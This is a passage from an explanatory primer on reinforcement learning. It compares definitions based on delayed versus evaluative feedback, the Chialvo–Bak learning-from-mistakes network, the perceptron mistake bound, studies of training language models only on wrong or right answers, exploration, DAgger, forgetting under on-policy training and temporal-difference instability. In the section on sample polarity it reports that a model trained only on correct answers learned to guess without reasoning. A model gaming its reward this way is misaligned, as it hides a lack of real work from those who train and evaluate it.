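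None of these methods adds a new source of information about whether an answer is right. The model's citations only affect how much of the reward or penalty each turn receives, and the result still depends on a correct answer that somebody supplied.

### Does delay define reinforcement learning?

Gros includes delay in the definition and says the learner can use the final reward either to rate individual actions or to reinforce the whole strategy. This definition covers temporal-difference learning, which rates the steps, and GRPO, which reinforces whole attempts. But it excludes the original panel, where each press gets immediate feedback and the agent still has to find the buttons by trial and error. It also fits the ship example poorly, since the penalties arrive at every step and only the effect of a turn is delayed.

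Sutton and Barto name trial-and-error search and delayed reward as the two most important distinguishing features of reinforcement learning. They associate delay with the most interesting and challenging cases, in which an action affects the next situation and, through it, later rewards. Delay is therefore typical but not necessary, so the panel still counts as reinforcement learning. Theorists study problems like the panel as contextual bandits and generally treat them as a simple kind of reinforcement learning.

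Delay alone does not make credit hard to assign, since the label for a weather forecast arrives late but still applies to that one forecast. Kühn and Stamatescu's *Learning with incomplete information* describes a harder case. They simulated a single artificial neuron with 100 inputs that had to sort random patterns into the same two classes as a "teacher" neuron with fixed weights. The learner received the patterns in bags of ten, and its only feedback was its error rate for the whole bag, which did not show which answers were wrong.

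The learning rule has two phases. As each pattern arrives, the learner strengthens the association it has just made, whether or not it was right. After the tenth pattern, it weakens all ten associations in proportion to the bag's error rate, again regardless of which were right. An association that is usually correct tends to occur in bags with fewer errors, so it is weakened less.

The outcome depended on the ratio between the strengthening and weakening steps. At a ratio of 0.120, the learner improved for a while and then fell back to guessing, whereas at 0.125 its error kept falling towards zero. A larger ratio was safer but slower. According to the theory, ten times as much practice eventually cuts the error to about 40% of its former level at a ratio of 0.125, but only to about 63% at 0.250. The method still worked when the learner forgot half of its answers, chosen at random, before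 the second phase.

The case is awkward because the problem is supervised if each bag contains only one pattern. There are two classes, so learning that an answer is wrong reveals the correct one, and Kühn and Stamatescu show that their rule then lies between two standard supervised rules. With ten patterns in a bag, the learner receives a judgement of its answers, the error rate, instead of the correct answers. The difficulty comes from sharing one result among ten answers, so the learner would face it even if the error rate arrived immediately after the tenth.

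| Case | Feedback names the answer | Arrives late | Several actions share it | Actions change later situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven lights, verdict after each press | No | No | No | No |
| Weather forecast | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bags of ten patterns | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chess | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Gros's definition covers the bags and chess. Sutton and Barto's features clearly fit chess, but they fit the bags less well, because the learner there always gives its current best answer and never tries an alternative to see what happens. If reinforcement learning means learning from evaluative feedback, the panel, the bags and chess all qualify and the forecast does not. This definition is the most useful one here because it depends on what the learner is told. Delay is then a further difficulty that some reinforcement learners face.

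The bags and chess also need different solutions. A chess player's position after ten moves contains evidence about how good those moves were, so a learned value can be used to assign blame before the game is over. Temporal-difference learning would not help with the bags, because the eleventh random pattern contains no evidence about the previous ten answers.

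## Learning from mistakes

Kühn and Stamatescu's learning rule both strengthens and weakens associations. In 1997, Dante Chialvo and the physicist Per Bak proposed an alternative to Hebbian learning, a network that never strengthens a connection for succeeding. Lasting weakening of synapses is almost as common in mammalian brains as lasting strengthening, and Chialvo and Bak suggested that learning sometimes happens mainly through weakening.

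### How the network changes

The network has an input unit for each light, an output unit for each button, and a layer of middle units in between. Every input unit connects to every middle unit, and every middle unit connects to every output unit. The connection strengths start as random numbers between 0 and 1.

1. The signal follows the strongest connection from that light's input unit to a middle unit.
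2. It then follows the strongest connection from that middle unit to an output unit, and the agent presses the corresponding button.
3. If the button is right, nothing changes.
4. If the button is wrong, both connections lose a fixed amount, δ. The network gives what they lost to other connections arriving at the same two units.

Suppose light three's strongest connection, at 0.90, leads to middle unit A, and its next strongest, at 0.85, leads to B. A's strongest connection leads to button two, which is wrong. If δ is 0.1, the connection from light three to A falls to 0.80, so the next signal goes to B. If B leads to the correct button, learning stops, although the connection to B is only 0.05 stronger than the connection to A.

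This also gives a simple solution to the credit-assignment problem. A network with 300 middle units has 4,200 connections, but each signal uses only two. Feedback can therefore go to the whole network at once if those two connections carry a temporary mark, such as a synaptic tag, that makes them respond to it.

### What the network learned

Chialvo and Bak first trained a network with seven inputs, 300 middle units and seven outputs to match each input to the output with the same number. This took a few hundred steps. They then changed the correct outputs five times, and each time the network learned the new arrangement. When they brought back the original arrangement, the network learned it much faster than before.

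They also built an agent that followed a moving target. Its seven inputs gave the target's relative position, and its seven outputs moved it left or right by various amounts. A move counted as a mistake if it did not bring the agent closer, so nobody had to specify the best move. After about 250 steps the agent tracked the target perfectly. Chialvo and Bak then interfered with it in four ways:

| Change | Result |
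|---|---|
| Inverted the inputs | Perfect tracking again after a few hundred steps |
| Randomised 75% of the connections | Quick reorganisation and falling error |
| Removed 75% of the middle layer's connections | Small errors, but no more perfect tracking |
| Removed 75% of the input connections | The agent moved off in the wrong direction |

The network can redirect a signal along any connection it still has, but it cannot grow new ones.

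### Does correction stop by itself?

Chialvo and Bak's first argument for learning from mistakes is that rewarding good responses has no natural end, while correcting mistakes stops once the network reaches its goal. Endlessly strengthening good responses creates what they call "deep holes", stable states that are hard to leave when the task changes.

This is a fair criticism of plain Hebbian learning and of some reward-based rules. Suppose a policy-gradient agent without a baseline has learned to press button five 99% of the time, and then the right button changes to two. With rewards of 1 and 0, its failures change nothing, and it tries button two only once in 600 presses on average. The Chialvo–Bak network would soon abandon button five. But a policy gradient with a baseline can also learn from those failures, and its updates shrink once the agent succeeds every time and the baseline predicts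 that success. The criticism therefore applies to rules that keep making changes after predictable successes, and not all reward-based rules do this.

Stopping early also has a drawback, because random noise can make a connection lose if its winning margin is tiny. Bak and Chialvo extended the model in *Adaptive learning by extremal dynamics and negative feedback* (2001) and found that the network can correct this by itself. They added noise of up to 0.02 to the signals. Each resulting mistake weakened the connection that had wrongly won, until no competitor was close enough to cause an error. The wider margins then brought back some of the network's slowness in adapting to new arrangements.

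Unreliable feedback causes more trouble. Suppose the correct button fails one time in ten, and every failure makes the network try a new route to a random button. In the long run, the network will press the correct button only 62.5% of the time and succeed about 56% of the time. An agent that ignored the occasional failure would succeed 90% of the time.

### Does a beginner learn more from its mistakes?

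The second argument is that a beginner makes more mistakes than correct choices, so a rule that uses mistakes has more chances to change the network. Gros rates learning from mistakes highly for the same reason.

A first press at the panel provides 0.59 bits on average. Successes account for 0.40 of those bits and failures for only 0.19, even though failures are six times as common, so more changes do not necessarily mean more learning. The network still uses its successes. Because it always follows the strongest route, leaving the connections alone after a success is enough to make it press the same button next time.

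The network makes poorer use of its failures because it weakens a route without recording which button failed, so the next middle unit may lead to the same wrong button. If the middle layer is large and each correction redirects the signal, every new attempt is a random guess among all seven buttons. The network then averages 42 mistakes, as many as an agent that changes only after success and twice as many as one that crosses off failures. Bak and Chialvo acknowledge that learning takes about as long as a random search. A search that records its failures is faster, contrary to their claim that no general search could be faster without prior knowledge.

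Chialvo and Bak found that, with a middle layer of fixed size, learning time grew roughly with the square of the number of inputs and outputs. A separate random search for each light would give that result, since *N* searches with *N* − 1 mistakes each add up to *N*(*N* − 1) mistakes. Chialvo and Bak contrast this with reinforcement models, whose learning time they say usually grows exponentially. The contrast depends on the model, because a simple table that crosses off failed buttons also makes a number of mistakes that grows with the square of *N*.

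### Remembering old successes

The 1997 paper reports that the simple network relearned an old arrangement quickly, but the 2001 paper states that it has no memory of old successes and must start from scratch. The size of the punishment, δ, may explain the difference. In the 1997 experiments δ was 0.01, which leaves a punished connection among the strongest. The 2001 paper allows values up to 1, large enough to make a connection weaker than nearly all its competitors.

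Bak and Chialvo's remedy was to punish a connection less if it had ever taken part in a success. They tested this in a randomly connected network with 200 middle units, five inputs and five outputs. After a mistake, the strength of a previously successful connection fell by 0.001, while that of any other fell by a random amount between 0 and 1. They then changed one correct output at a time, 700 times in all. The network took hundreds or thousands of steps to learn early changes, but typically ten or fewer to learn later ones, because by then it was mostly switching between old routes that were only slightly weaker than the active ones.

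This version also learns from success, even though it receives no reward signal. A connection that fires and is not punished has to keep some lasting record of its success, and that record affects how the connection changes later.

The 2001 paper also reports results on harder tasks. In the parity problem, the network had to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contained an odd or even number of ones. It learned this for strings of up to six digits, using 3,000 middle units. The learning time grew as the number of possible strings raised to the power 1.4. Since each extra digit doubles the number of strings, it multiplies the learning time by about 2.6.

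In another task, the network had to produce four outputs in order, and feedback came only at the end. It learned the last output after 4 time steps, the last two after 35, the last three after 57 and the whole sequence after 67. The knowledge spread backwards from the end, as values do in temporal-difference learning. But Bak and Chialvo helped the network by starting many attempts partway through the sequence.

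### How large the middle layer must be

Two lights interfere with each other if their strongest connections lead to the same middle unit, because they then produce the same output. Correcting that output for one light may ruin it for the other. If each light's strongest connection leads to a random middle unit, the chance that at least two of seven lights share a middle unit is 94% with ten middle units, 41% with 42 and 7% with 300.

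Wakeling (2002), in *Critical behavior of a biologically inspired neural network model*, found a sharp transition when the number of middle units equals the number of inputs times one less than the number of outputs. For seven lights and seven buttons, that is 7 × 6 = 42. Networks with fewer middle units make very many mistakes because they keep destroying routes they have already learned. As middle units are added beyond this point, the number of mistakes falls towards a minimum. This explains why Chialvo and Bak found that a tenfold larger middle layer could make learning a hundred times faster, and why the improvement can't continue forever.

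Wakeling also changed one correct output at a time to test how trained networks adapt. At the transition, most changes took few corrections, but some made the network reorganise almost all its active routes. Physicists call such a state critical. Wakeling found that reaching it depends on having the right number of middle units, although Bak had hoped that the network would reach it without tuning. In simple tasks the critical state is a disadvantage, because a larger network adapts with less disruption. Wakeling suggested that the large reorganisations might be useful when a task has several good answers, since the network otherwise never leaves an answer that works.

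### An older machine and a possible new one

Learning from negative feedback alone was not new. Cosma Shalizi's *Notes on a Talk Entitled "Is the Brain Critical?" by Per Bak* (1997) compared an earlier model of Bak's with the homeostat, a machine built by the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. According to Shalizi, the homeostat discarded all its connections after a failure and started again at random. Bak's earlier model also strengthened connections after success, so the comparison fits the Chialvo–Bak network better than it fits that model.

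After a mistake, the Chialvo–Bak network changes only the route that failed. A learner at the panel that replaced all seven answers after any mistake would have to get all seven right at once by luck.

Shalizi also objected that animals do not respond to errors this way. A cyclist who meets broken glass swerves without flailing or forgetting part of how to pedal. The milder punishment in the 2001 model partly addresses this objection, because the network usually tries old successful routes before it searches at random. But it chooses among those routes according to their strengths, regardless of which one suits the situation.

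*Learning by mistakes in memristor networks* (Carbajal, Martin and Chialvo, 2020) adapted the rule for electronic hardware. A memristor is a component whose resistance depends on the voltages previously applied to it, so it can serve as a connection with a memory. A small voltage at an input shows which output receives the most current. If that output is wrong, a larger reversed voltage between the input and that output raises the resistance of the paths that join them. The method needs no access to the middle of the network, so one design with 2,400 memristors required contact with only six nodes.

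Carbajal and colleagues tested the design only in computer simulations, with three or four inputs and outputs. The simulated networks learned arbitrary arrangements if the middle layer was large enough, and recovered after small random changes to their resistances. Corrections can only raise the resistances, and the average kept growing as the networks learned more arrangements. A real memristor has a maximum resistance, so a physical device that never stopped learning would eventually need a reset.

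### The perceptron

The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s, also changes only after errors, but it receives the correct answer. It answers +1 or −1 according to the sign of *w*·*x*, the weighted sum of its inputs. If the correct answer is *y* and the perceptron gives the other one, it changes its weights to

*w* + *yx*

In 1962 Albert Novikoff published a proof that this rule can make only a limited number of mistakes. Suppose no input is longer than *R*, and some weight vector *u* of length 1 classifies every example correctly with a margin of at least γ, so that *y*(*u*·*x*) ≥ γ. The weights *w* start at zero.

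- Each mistake increases *u*·*w* by at least γ. After *M* mistakes, *u*·*w* is therefore at least *M*γ.
- Each mistake increases the squared length of *w* by at most *R*², because *y*(*w*·*x*) is never positive when the perceptron is wrong. After *M* mistakes, the length of *w* is therefore at most *R*√*M*.

Since *u* has length 1, *u*·*w* cannot exceed the length of *w*. So *M*γ ≤ *R*√*M*, which gives

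*M* ≤ (*R*/γ)²

The limit holds for any number of examples, in any order. For a panel with seven lights and two buttons, each light can have its own input, which is 1 when the light is on and 0 otherwise. Then *R* is 1 and the best margin is 1/√7, so the perceptron makes at most seven mistakes, one per light. But if no set of weights classifies every example correctly, the perceptron's weights never stop changing.

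With seven buttons, the corresponding rule raises the score of the button the instructor names and lowers the score of the one the agent pressed. If the instructor reports only "wrong", the agent can still lower the score of the button it pressed, but it does not know which score to raise, so it makes 21 mistakes on average instead of 6. Both agents learn only from mistakes, and the difference comes entirely from what the feedback contains.

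### A fourth category or a rule within the others?

A mistake-driven rule determines which outcomes change the learner, but not what information the learner receives about them. Five learners from the preceding sections illustrate this.

| Learner | Feedback | Changes after |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | The correct answer | Mistakes only |
| Cross-entropy update | The correct answer | Every example |
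| Chialvo–Bak network | Right or wrong | Mistakes only |
| Policy gradient with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline | Right or wrong | Successes only |
| Widrow's blackjack unit | Win or loss | Wins and losses |

The same rule can work without a teacher or a reward. An agent that predicts the next light could change its parameters only when a prediction is wrong, which would be self-supervised learning from mistakes. Learning from mistakes is therefore not a fourth category alongside the usual three. Bak and Chialvo similarly classed their own model as reinforcement learning with an external critic, except that its connections ignore positive signals.

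Gros's separate entry still highlights something useful for an autonomous agent: a mistake-driven learner needs only a signal, such as hunger or pain, when things go wrong. But something must still determine when to send that signal. Bak and Chialvo assume that evolution has built this judgement into the animal, and state that the brain cannot learn what counts as good or bad.

### Language models that learn only from wrong answers

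The same question has come up again for language models, because a program can check their answers to mathematics problems. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) had models attempt 7,500 problems, eight times each per round. They trained one copy of each model only on its wrong answers, with a reward of −1, and another only on its right answers, with a reward of +1.

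Qwen3-4B, a small general model, solved 94.0% of the test problems in one attempt after training only on its wrong answers. GRPO, which uses both right and wrong answers, gave 93.9%. Training only on right answers did not improve the model. But Qwen3-4B already scored 94.5% in its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. The training used the non-thinking mode, so it mostly brought out an ability the model already had.

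Results for a second model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, show how diversity changed. The last column gives the share of problems the model solved at least once in 256 attempts.

| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Both, with right answers at one-tenth weight | 76.6% | 96.7% |

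Training on right answers made the model better at its first attempt but left it unable to solve some problems it had occasionally solved before. Training on wrong answers gave nearly the same improvement without that loss.

### Where the probability goes

A wrong answer does not show the model what the right one is. To see how it can help, take a single token. If the model produces token *b* in a wrong answer, Zhu and colleagues show that the scores change by

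Δ*h*(*b*) = −απ(*b*)(1 − π(*b*)) for that token, and
Δ*h*(*c*) = απ(*b*)π(*c*) for each of the others.

The other tokens gain in proportion to the probabilities they already have. Suppose a model gives "12" a probability of 50%, "14" 30%, "16" 15% and "41" 5%, and wrongly answers "12". With α = 1, the probability of "12" falls to 41%, while "14" rises to 37%, "16" to 17% and "41" to 5.4%. This is good progress if the right answer is "14" and almost none if it is "41". Most of the useful information in this update therefore comes from the model's earlier training. At the panel, where all seven buttons start out equally likely, the other six would gain equally and the agent would have to find the right one by elimination.

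The two kinds of training are also more alike than they look. The probabilities of right and wrong answers add up to 1, so making wrong answers less likely is the same as making right answers more likely. The two objectives that Zhu and colleagues define differ only by a constant, so their average gradients are identical. A reward of 0 for right and −1 for wrong is the usual 1 and 0 with a baseline of 1 subtracted. The different results must come from the randomness of individual steps and from practical details, such as the limits on each update.

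Randomness can explain the loss of diversity. Suppose buttons five and six both work for some light, and an agent presses each half the time. An agent that trains on failures stays the same because it never fails, while one that trains on successes changes after every press. With α = 1, pressing button five once raises its probability from 50% to 73%, so button five is also more likely to get the next increase. The average change at the start is zero, but these random steps build up until the agent nearly always presses the same button. This case is the strongest support for Chialvo and Bak's argument that correction stops by itself, because a learner that no longer makes mistakes keeps the alternatives it still has.

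### When the model is usually wrong

*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics and on SynLogic, a collection of logic puzzles that neither model could solve at first. The "both" column is for DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

| Model and task | Before training | Both | Wrong answers only | Right answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
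| Qwen, mathematics | 40.8% | 71.0% | 68.7% | 70.3% |
| Llama, mathematics | 32.5% | 38.6% | 36.9% | 35.7% |
| Qwen, logic puzzles | 1.5% | 42.6% | 1.5% | 24.8% |
| Llama, logic puzzles | 0.8% | 21.0% | 0.0% | 13.0% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that training on wrong answers works only where the model is already strong. This may be because a model that is right 1.5% of the time gets about 66 penalties for every success, and each penalty moves probability towards other answers that are almost certainly wrong too. The penalties still push the model in the right direction on average, but noise hides this. Successes are rare, but each one moves the model towards an answer that works. Training on wrong answers alone was least useful to the models that produced the most of them, which is nearly the opposite of Chialvo and Bak's claim about beginners.

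Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that the effect of training a model on only its right answers or only its wrong answers depended on the model. A mathematics model improved with either kind alone, but less than with both. A model that had already learned to reason from a stronger model's solutions got worse with either kind alone. Qwen3-8B-Base learned to guess without working through the problem when trained on only its right answers. With only its wrong answers, it made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled text, because the penalties kept pushing probability away from likely tokens and towards irrelevant ones.

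Zhu and colleagues also saw performance decline when they trained on wrong answers for hundreds of steps. Giving right answers one-tenth of their usual weight prevented this. Tang and colleagues got the best results in one of their models when right answers had half the weight of wrong ones. Both results favour training on a mixture that gives wrong answers more weight, though they differ on how much more.

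### Imitating mistakes, and choosing better ones

A model can also learn from wrong solutions by imitating them, which makes them more likely instead of less. In *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a 14-billion-parameter model on 19,000 solutions from a stronger reasoning model. One copy was trained only on solutions with correct final answers, and another only on solutions to the same problems with incorrect ones. On AIME24, a difficult mathematics competition, the first copy scored 52.75% and the second 41.67%. The standard instruction-trained version of the same model scored 10.00%, but it had been trained differently, so the difference in scores doesn't precisely measure the gain from imitation.

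A long solution with a wrong answer may contain many correct steps, and Yang and colleagues found that such solutions often include checks, corrections and changes of approach. The learner can copy these habits along with the errors. This is supervised learning from another model's examples. The wrong final answers are a defect in those examples and lower the learner's score by about eleven percentage points.

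Some mistakes may be more informative than others. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write convincing solutions that ended in wrong answers. They paired these with correct solutions and trained other models to prefer the correct ones. All the models had already been through reinforcement learning. The study averaged scores over seven tests.

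| Model | Reinforcement learning only | With ordinary wrong answers | With plausible wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.43 | 38.86 | 39.89 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.14 | 28.28 | 32.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.53 | 24.01 | 24.77 |

Training on plausible mistakes worked better than training on ordinary ones in all three models, which fits the idea that near misses mark the boundary between right and wrong more precisely. But the gains over reinforcement learning alone are only 0.24 to 0.55 points. Di and colleagues claim an average improvement of 2.03 points over models trained by reinforcement learning, but that figure matches the gap between their method and a 7B model that was also trained to imitate wrong solutions after its reinforcement learning.

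### Is negative feedback structurally superior?

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that negative feedback has a basic advantage. The argument runs as follows:

1. Which of two answers is better depends on many criteria that interact and vary with the context, so no finite set of comparisons can fully express what people prefer.
2. Faults such as false statements or dangerous instructions are separate, and somebody can check for each one individually.
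3. Each new prohibition narrows the range of acceptable answers, whereas new preferences can conflict with old ones.
4. Training on what people reject should therefore converge, while training on what they prefer picks up superficial features, such as agreement with the user.

Cheng supports this with Karl Popper's point that one counterexample refutes a general claim, while no number of confirmations can prove it. The paper reports no new experiments and relies partly on results from Zhu and colleagues.

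Those results do not test the argument, because Zhu and colleagues used the same program to identify right and wrong answers. Both kinds of training therefore had a signal that was easy to check, and neither involved preferences. Popper's asymmetry does not support the argument either, because it applies to general claims, not to the answer to a single problem.

Whether negative feedback carries more information than positive feedback, as Cheng also holds, depends on how often the learner succeeds. A success is far more informative than a failure for a beginner at the panel, but when an agent is right nine times in ten, a failure provides 3.32 bits and a success only 0.15. This fits the experiments with language models, in which wrong answers were most useful to models that were already fairly good.

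The argument is more convincing for safety rules, where it is often easier to say what a system must not do than to describe the ideal response. A model that learned only from prohibitions could satisfy all of them by returning an empty response, and Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive feedback.

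## What a reinforcement learner determines for itself

A reinforcement learner gets its examples by acting, so its behaviour helps determine its training. Many reinforcement learners also build their targets from their own predictions. Gros makes the stronger claim that an autonomous system selects its own reward, which would make reinforcement learning fundamentally unsupervised. These claims need separate treatment because an agent may have a lot of control over its data but none over its reward.

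### How an agent can lock itself out

At the panel, the agent chooses which button to press but doesn't affect which light comes on. Its choice of buttons alone can leave it stuck with the worse one. Suppose one light has two possible buttons. Button two gives a reward of 1 half the time and otherwise 0, while button five gives a reward of 1 nine times in ten and otherwise 0. The agent tries each button once, then always presses the one with the higher average reward. There is a 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% chance that button five fails on its only trial and button two succeeds. Button five's average is then 0, and button two's average will always stay above 0. The agent will therefore press button two forever, receiving on average 0.4 less reward per press than button five would give. More experience can't correct the mistake, because the agent never tries button five again.

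An instructor would have told the agent that button five was better, whichever button it pressed. An agent that gets only rewards has to explore, which means sometimes choosing an action that does not look best in order to learn more about it. The simplest method is to pick a button at random on, say, one press in ten. An agent using this method will eventually discover that button five is better, but it will still press button two on one press in twenty. The designer can make random presses rarer over time, though the agent will then be slower to notice if button two improves.

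A more selective method gives each button a score and presses the button with the highest:

score = average reward + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

Here *t* is the number of presses so far for this light, and *n* is the number of times the agent has pressed that button. The second term is a bonus that grows the longer the agent goes without pressing a button. In the example, even if button two gives a reward every time, button five has the higher score by the seventh press, so the agent tries it again.

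A policy gradient method explores as long as its policy remains random. A model that always gives the same answer gets no information about other answers, which is one reason it matters that language models lose diversity when they are trained only on their own correct answers.

### How small imitation errors grow

Copying an expert may not remove the need for exploration, because the copy learns from situations the expert reached but has to act in those it reaches itself. Suppose a robot imitating a driver makes an error on one step in a thousand. If it recovers immediately, the number of errors grows in proportion to the length of the drive. But if an error takes it off the road, where the driver never went, it may not have learned how to get back. The table covers the worst case, in which every step after the first error is also wrong.

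| Steps in the drive | Expected errors if it recovers | Expected errors if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 |

Going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the errors in the last column by about 89. In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved that if an imitator errs with probability ε in situations the expert encounters, and the loss at each step is at most 1, its total loss over *T* steps can exceed the expert's by as much as *T*²ε. This is the worst case, and tasks where the imitator can recover from its errors will give results closer to the middle column.

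More demonstrations of the same kind may not help much, because a good driver rarely demonstrates how to get out of a ditch. In 2011 Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a method called DAgger (dataset aggregation), which collects the missing examples:

1. Train the learner on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
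4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on all of it and repeat from the second step.

The extra penalty then grows with *T*ε, multiplied by the largest penalty a single error can cause if the expert takes over afterwards. In a kart-racing game, their learner stopped falling off the track after fifteen rounds, while ordinary imitation hardly improved with more laps of data. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) call this a seminal result because a learner can do better by training on situations it reaches itself, even when the same expert gives the answers.

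In DAgger, the learner's behaviour determines which situations it learns about, as in reinforcement learning, but the feedback is instructive, meaning that a teacher supplies the correct action. The teacher must remain available and know what to do in situations that a competent person would never have got into.

Language models face the same difficulty, because each word they write becomes part of the input for the next. In ordinary distillation, a small student model trains on text that a larger teacher model wrote. In on-policy distillation, which Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues developed in 2023, the student writes the text and the teacher gives its probabilities for the next token at each point. If the student writes "7 × 8 = 54", the teacher's probabilities show that "56" should have come after the equals sign. They also show how to continue after "54", perhaps by correcting it, which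 the teacher's own text would seldom demonstrate.

This feedback is instructive if the student receives the teacher's probabilities for every possible token. Some versions use only the teacher's probability for the token the student wrote. The same teacher's feedback is then evaluative, because it only scores the student's choice.

### Why on-policy training forgets less

On-policy data, meaning experience from the learner's own current behaviour, also seem to protect what a model already knows. Neural networks often lose old abilities when they learn new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. This is especially serious for an agent that never stops learning, since nobody will restore the abilities it loses.

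Shenfeld and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of copies with supervised fine-tuning and dozens with reinforcement learning (GRPO), using different settings, so that they could compare copies that did equally well on the new task. Reinforcement learning barely changed the models' scores on unrelated tests, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them, most sharply after training on mathematics.

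The amount of forgetting depended on how far a model's behaviour on the new task had moved from what it did before. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ π₀(*y*) log(π₀(*y*)/π(*y*))

Here π₀(*y*) is the original model's probability of output *y*, and π(*y*) is the trained model's. The divergence is zero if the two models give every output the same probability, and large if the trained model gives very low probability to outputs that the original often produced.

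They examined this more closely with a small network trained to output any digit of the same parity as a handwritten one. For a picture of a 4, both "4" and "0" are correct. Suppose the network starts with a probability of 60% for "4", 5% for each of the other four even digits, and 20% for the odd digits together. It can reach 99% accuracy by scaling up all the even digits, which gives "4" about 74% and a divergence of 0.43. But if an instructor labels every even picture "0", the network may end up with 95% for "0" and 1% for each of the other even digits. Its accuracy is still 99%, but the divergence is 3.15.

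A reward for correct parity does not favour "0" over "4", so the network can keep most of its old behaviour. A curve based on the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network, across both supervised and reinforcement learning, and 71% in the language models. When Shenfeld and colleagues gave the small network labels chosen to keep the divergence as low as possible, supervised learning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore has no special protection against forgetting, but it tends to find a solution near the original model because it can strengthen only outputs the model already produces with some frequency.

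Shenfeld and colleagues found that a plain policy gradient with rewards of 1 and 0, which ignores failures, also kept the divergence small. This is evidence against the explanation that penalties for wrong answers, which supervised fine-tuning lacks, protect old abilities. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of a different penalty, which developers often add to reinforcement learning to discourage a model from moving away from its original version. Removing it made little difference in most of their comparisons, which covered Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters.

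Chen and colleagues also tested how fresh the data must be. A model that trained on its own correct answers forgot much less if it wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the questions. Answers it had written only once, before training, were not enough.

That last result is odd given the digit experiment. If we delete the original model's wrong answers, the rest follow exactly the distribution that is closest to the original model among all distributions with only correct answers. Imitating an unlimited supply of these answers should cause as little forgetting as the specially chosen labels did. It did not, probably because the supply was limited. A model trained repeatedly on the same few answers can learn their accidental details as well as what made them correct.

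On-policy data may not help every learner. Chen and colleagues simulated a policy as a single bell curve that had to move from an old task to a new one. By the time it had gained 0.9 of the possible overlap with the new task, it had lost 0.70 of its overlap with the old task under reinforcement learning and 0.64 under supervised learning. When they gave the policy a separate curve for each task, it lost almost nothing under reinforcement learning and 0.12 under supervised learning. The advantage of on-policy data seems to require a learner that can change one part of its behaviour without changing the rest.

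*TMS* (2026) attributes much of the difference in forgetting between supervised and reinforcement learning to whether the supervision keeps up with the model's changing policy, and reports that training without rewards can approximate reinforcement learning's reduced forgetting. This benefit therefore comes from the learner's part in determining its data rather than from the reward, and a supervised learner can share it.

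### Targets made from predictions

In temporal-difference learning, the target for the value of a state is *R* + γ*V*, where *R* is the next reward, γ is a discount factor, and *V* is the learner's own estimate of the next state's value. Because each estimate is trained partly on another, it might seem that the learner could settle on values its rewards don't support.

With a table of values, the rewards prevent this. Suppose every estimate is wrong by at most 10, and γ is 0.9. The rewards are real, so only the second part of the target can be wrong, by at most 9 on average. Once every estimate has moved to its average target, the largest error is at most 9, then 8.1, and after 22 rounds it is below 1. In practice the agent sees individual outcomes and not averages, so it also needs step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate. If it keeps visiting every state, its estimates then converge to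 the true values of its policy. (The policy itself may still be poor.)

A neural network is less safe, because changing the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others. The standard example has two states and a single parameter, *w*. The network estimates the value of the first state as *w* and the second as 2*w*. The first state always leads to the second, and there is never a reward, so both values should be 0.

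If *w* starts at 10, with γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, the first state's estimate is 10 and its target is 0.99 × 20, or 19.8. The error is 9.8, so *w* rises to 10.98. This increase also raises the second state's estimate to 21.96, which makes the next error larger. If the learner trains only on this step, *w* grows by 9.8% with each update and passes 1,000 after 50 updates. A smaller α slows the growth but doesn't stop it.

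An agent that learns from its own complete runs would also experience what follows the second state. Suppose the run ends there with no reward. The second estimate then has a target of 0, and correcting it lowers *w* by 40%, because the error is 2*w* and the estimate changes twice as fast as *w*. Each complete run therefore multiplies *w* by 1.098 × 0.6, or about 0.66, so *w* soon approaches its correct value of 0.

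Learning can become unstable when it combines shared parameters, bootstrapping, and training on data that do not match the policy under evaluation. Researchers call this combination the deadly triad. A learner can avoid this kind of instability by giving up any one of the three. If the estimates are linear in the parameters and the data come from the learner's own policy, temporal-difference learning settles near the best values the parameters can represent, although the possible error grows as γ approaches 1. The full combination does not always fail, and engineers often make it more stable by computing the targets from an older copy of the network, which they update only occasionally.

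Targets that an agent computes from its own estimates can also be too high without growing indefinitely. Some methods use the highest estimated value among the available actions as the target. If seven buttons are all worth 0, and the agent's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average about 1.35. The agent then passes this overestimate back to earlier states. One remedy is to keep two sets of estimates, using one to pick the best button and the other to value it.

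The learner computes the individual targets, but when learning converges, the rewards determine the final values. An agent that starts out expecting a large reward from a worthless state will lower its estimate as it keeps visiting that state and receiving nothing.

### Gros's argument about reward

Gros concludes that reinforcement learning is unsupervised because "the system has to select autonomously what it accepts as a reward signal." With the steps that the rest of the primer supplies, the argument is:

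1. Nobody outside an autonomous system may change its connections directly.
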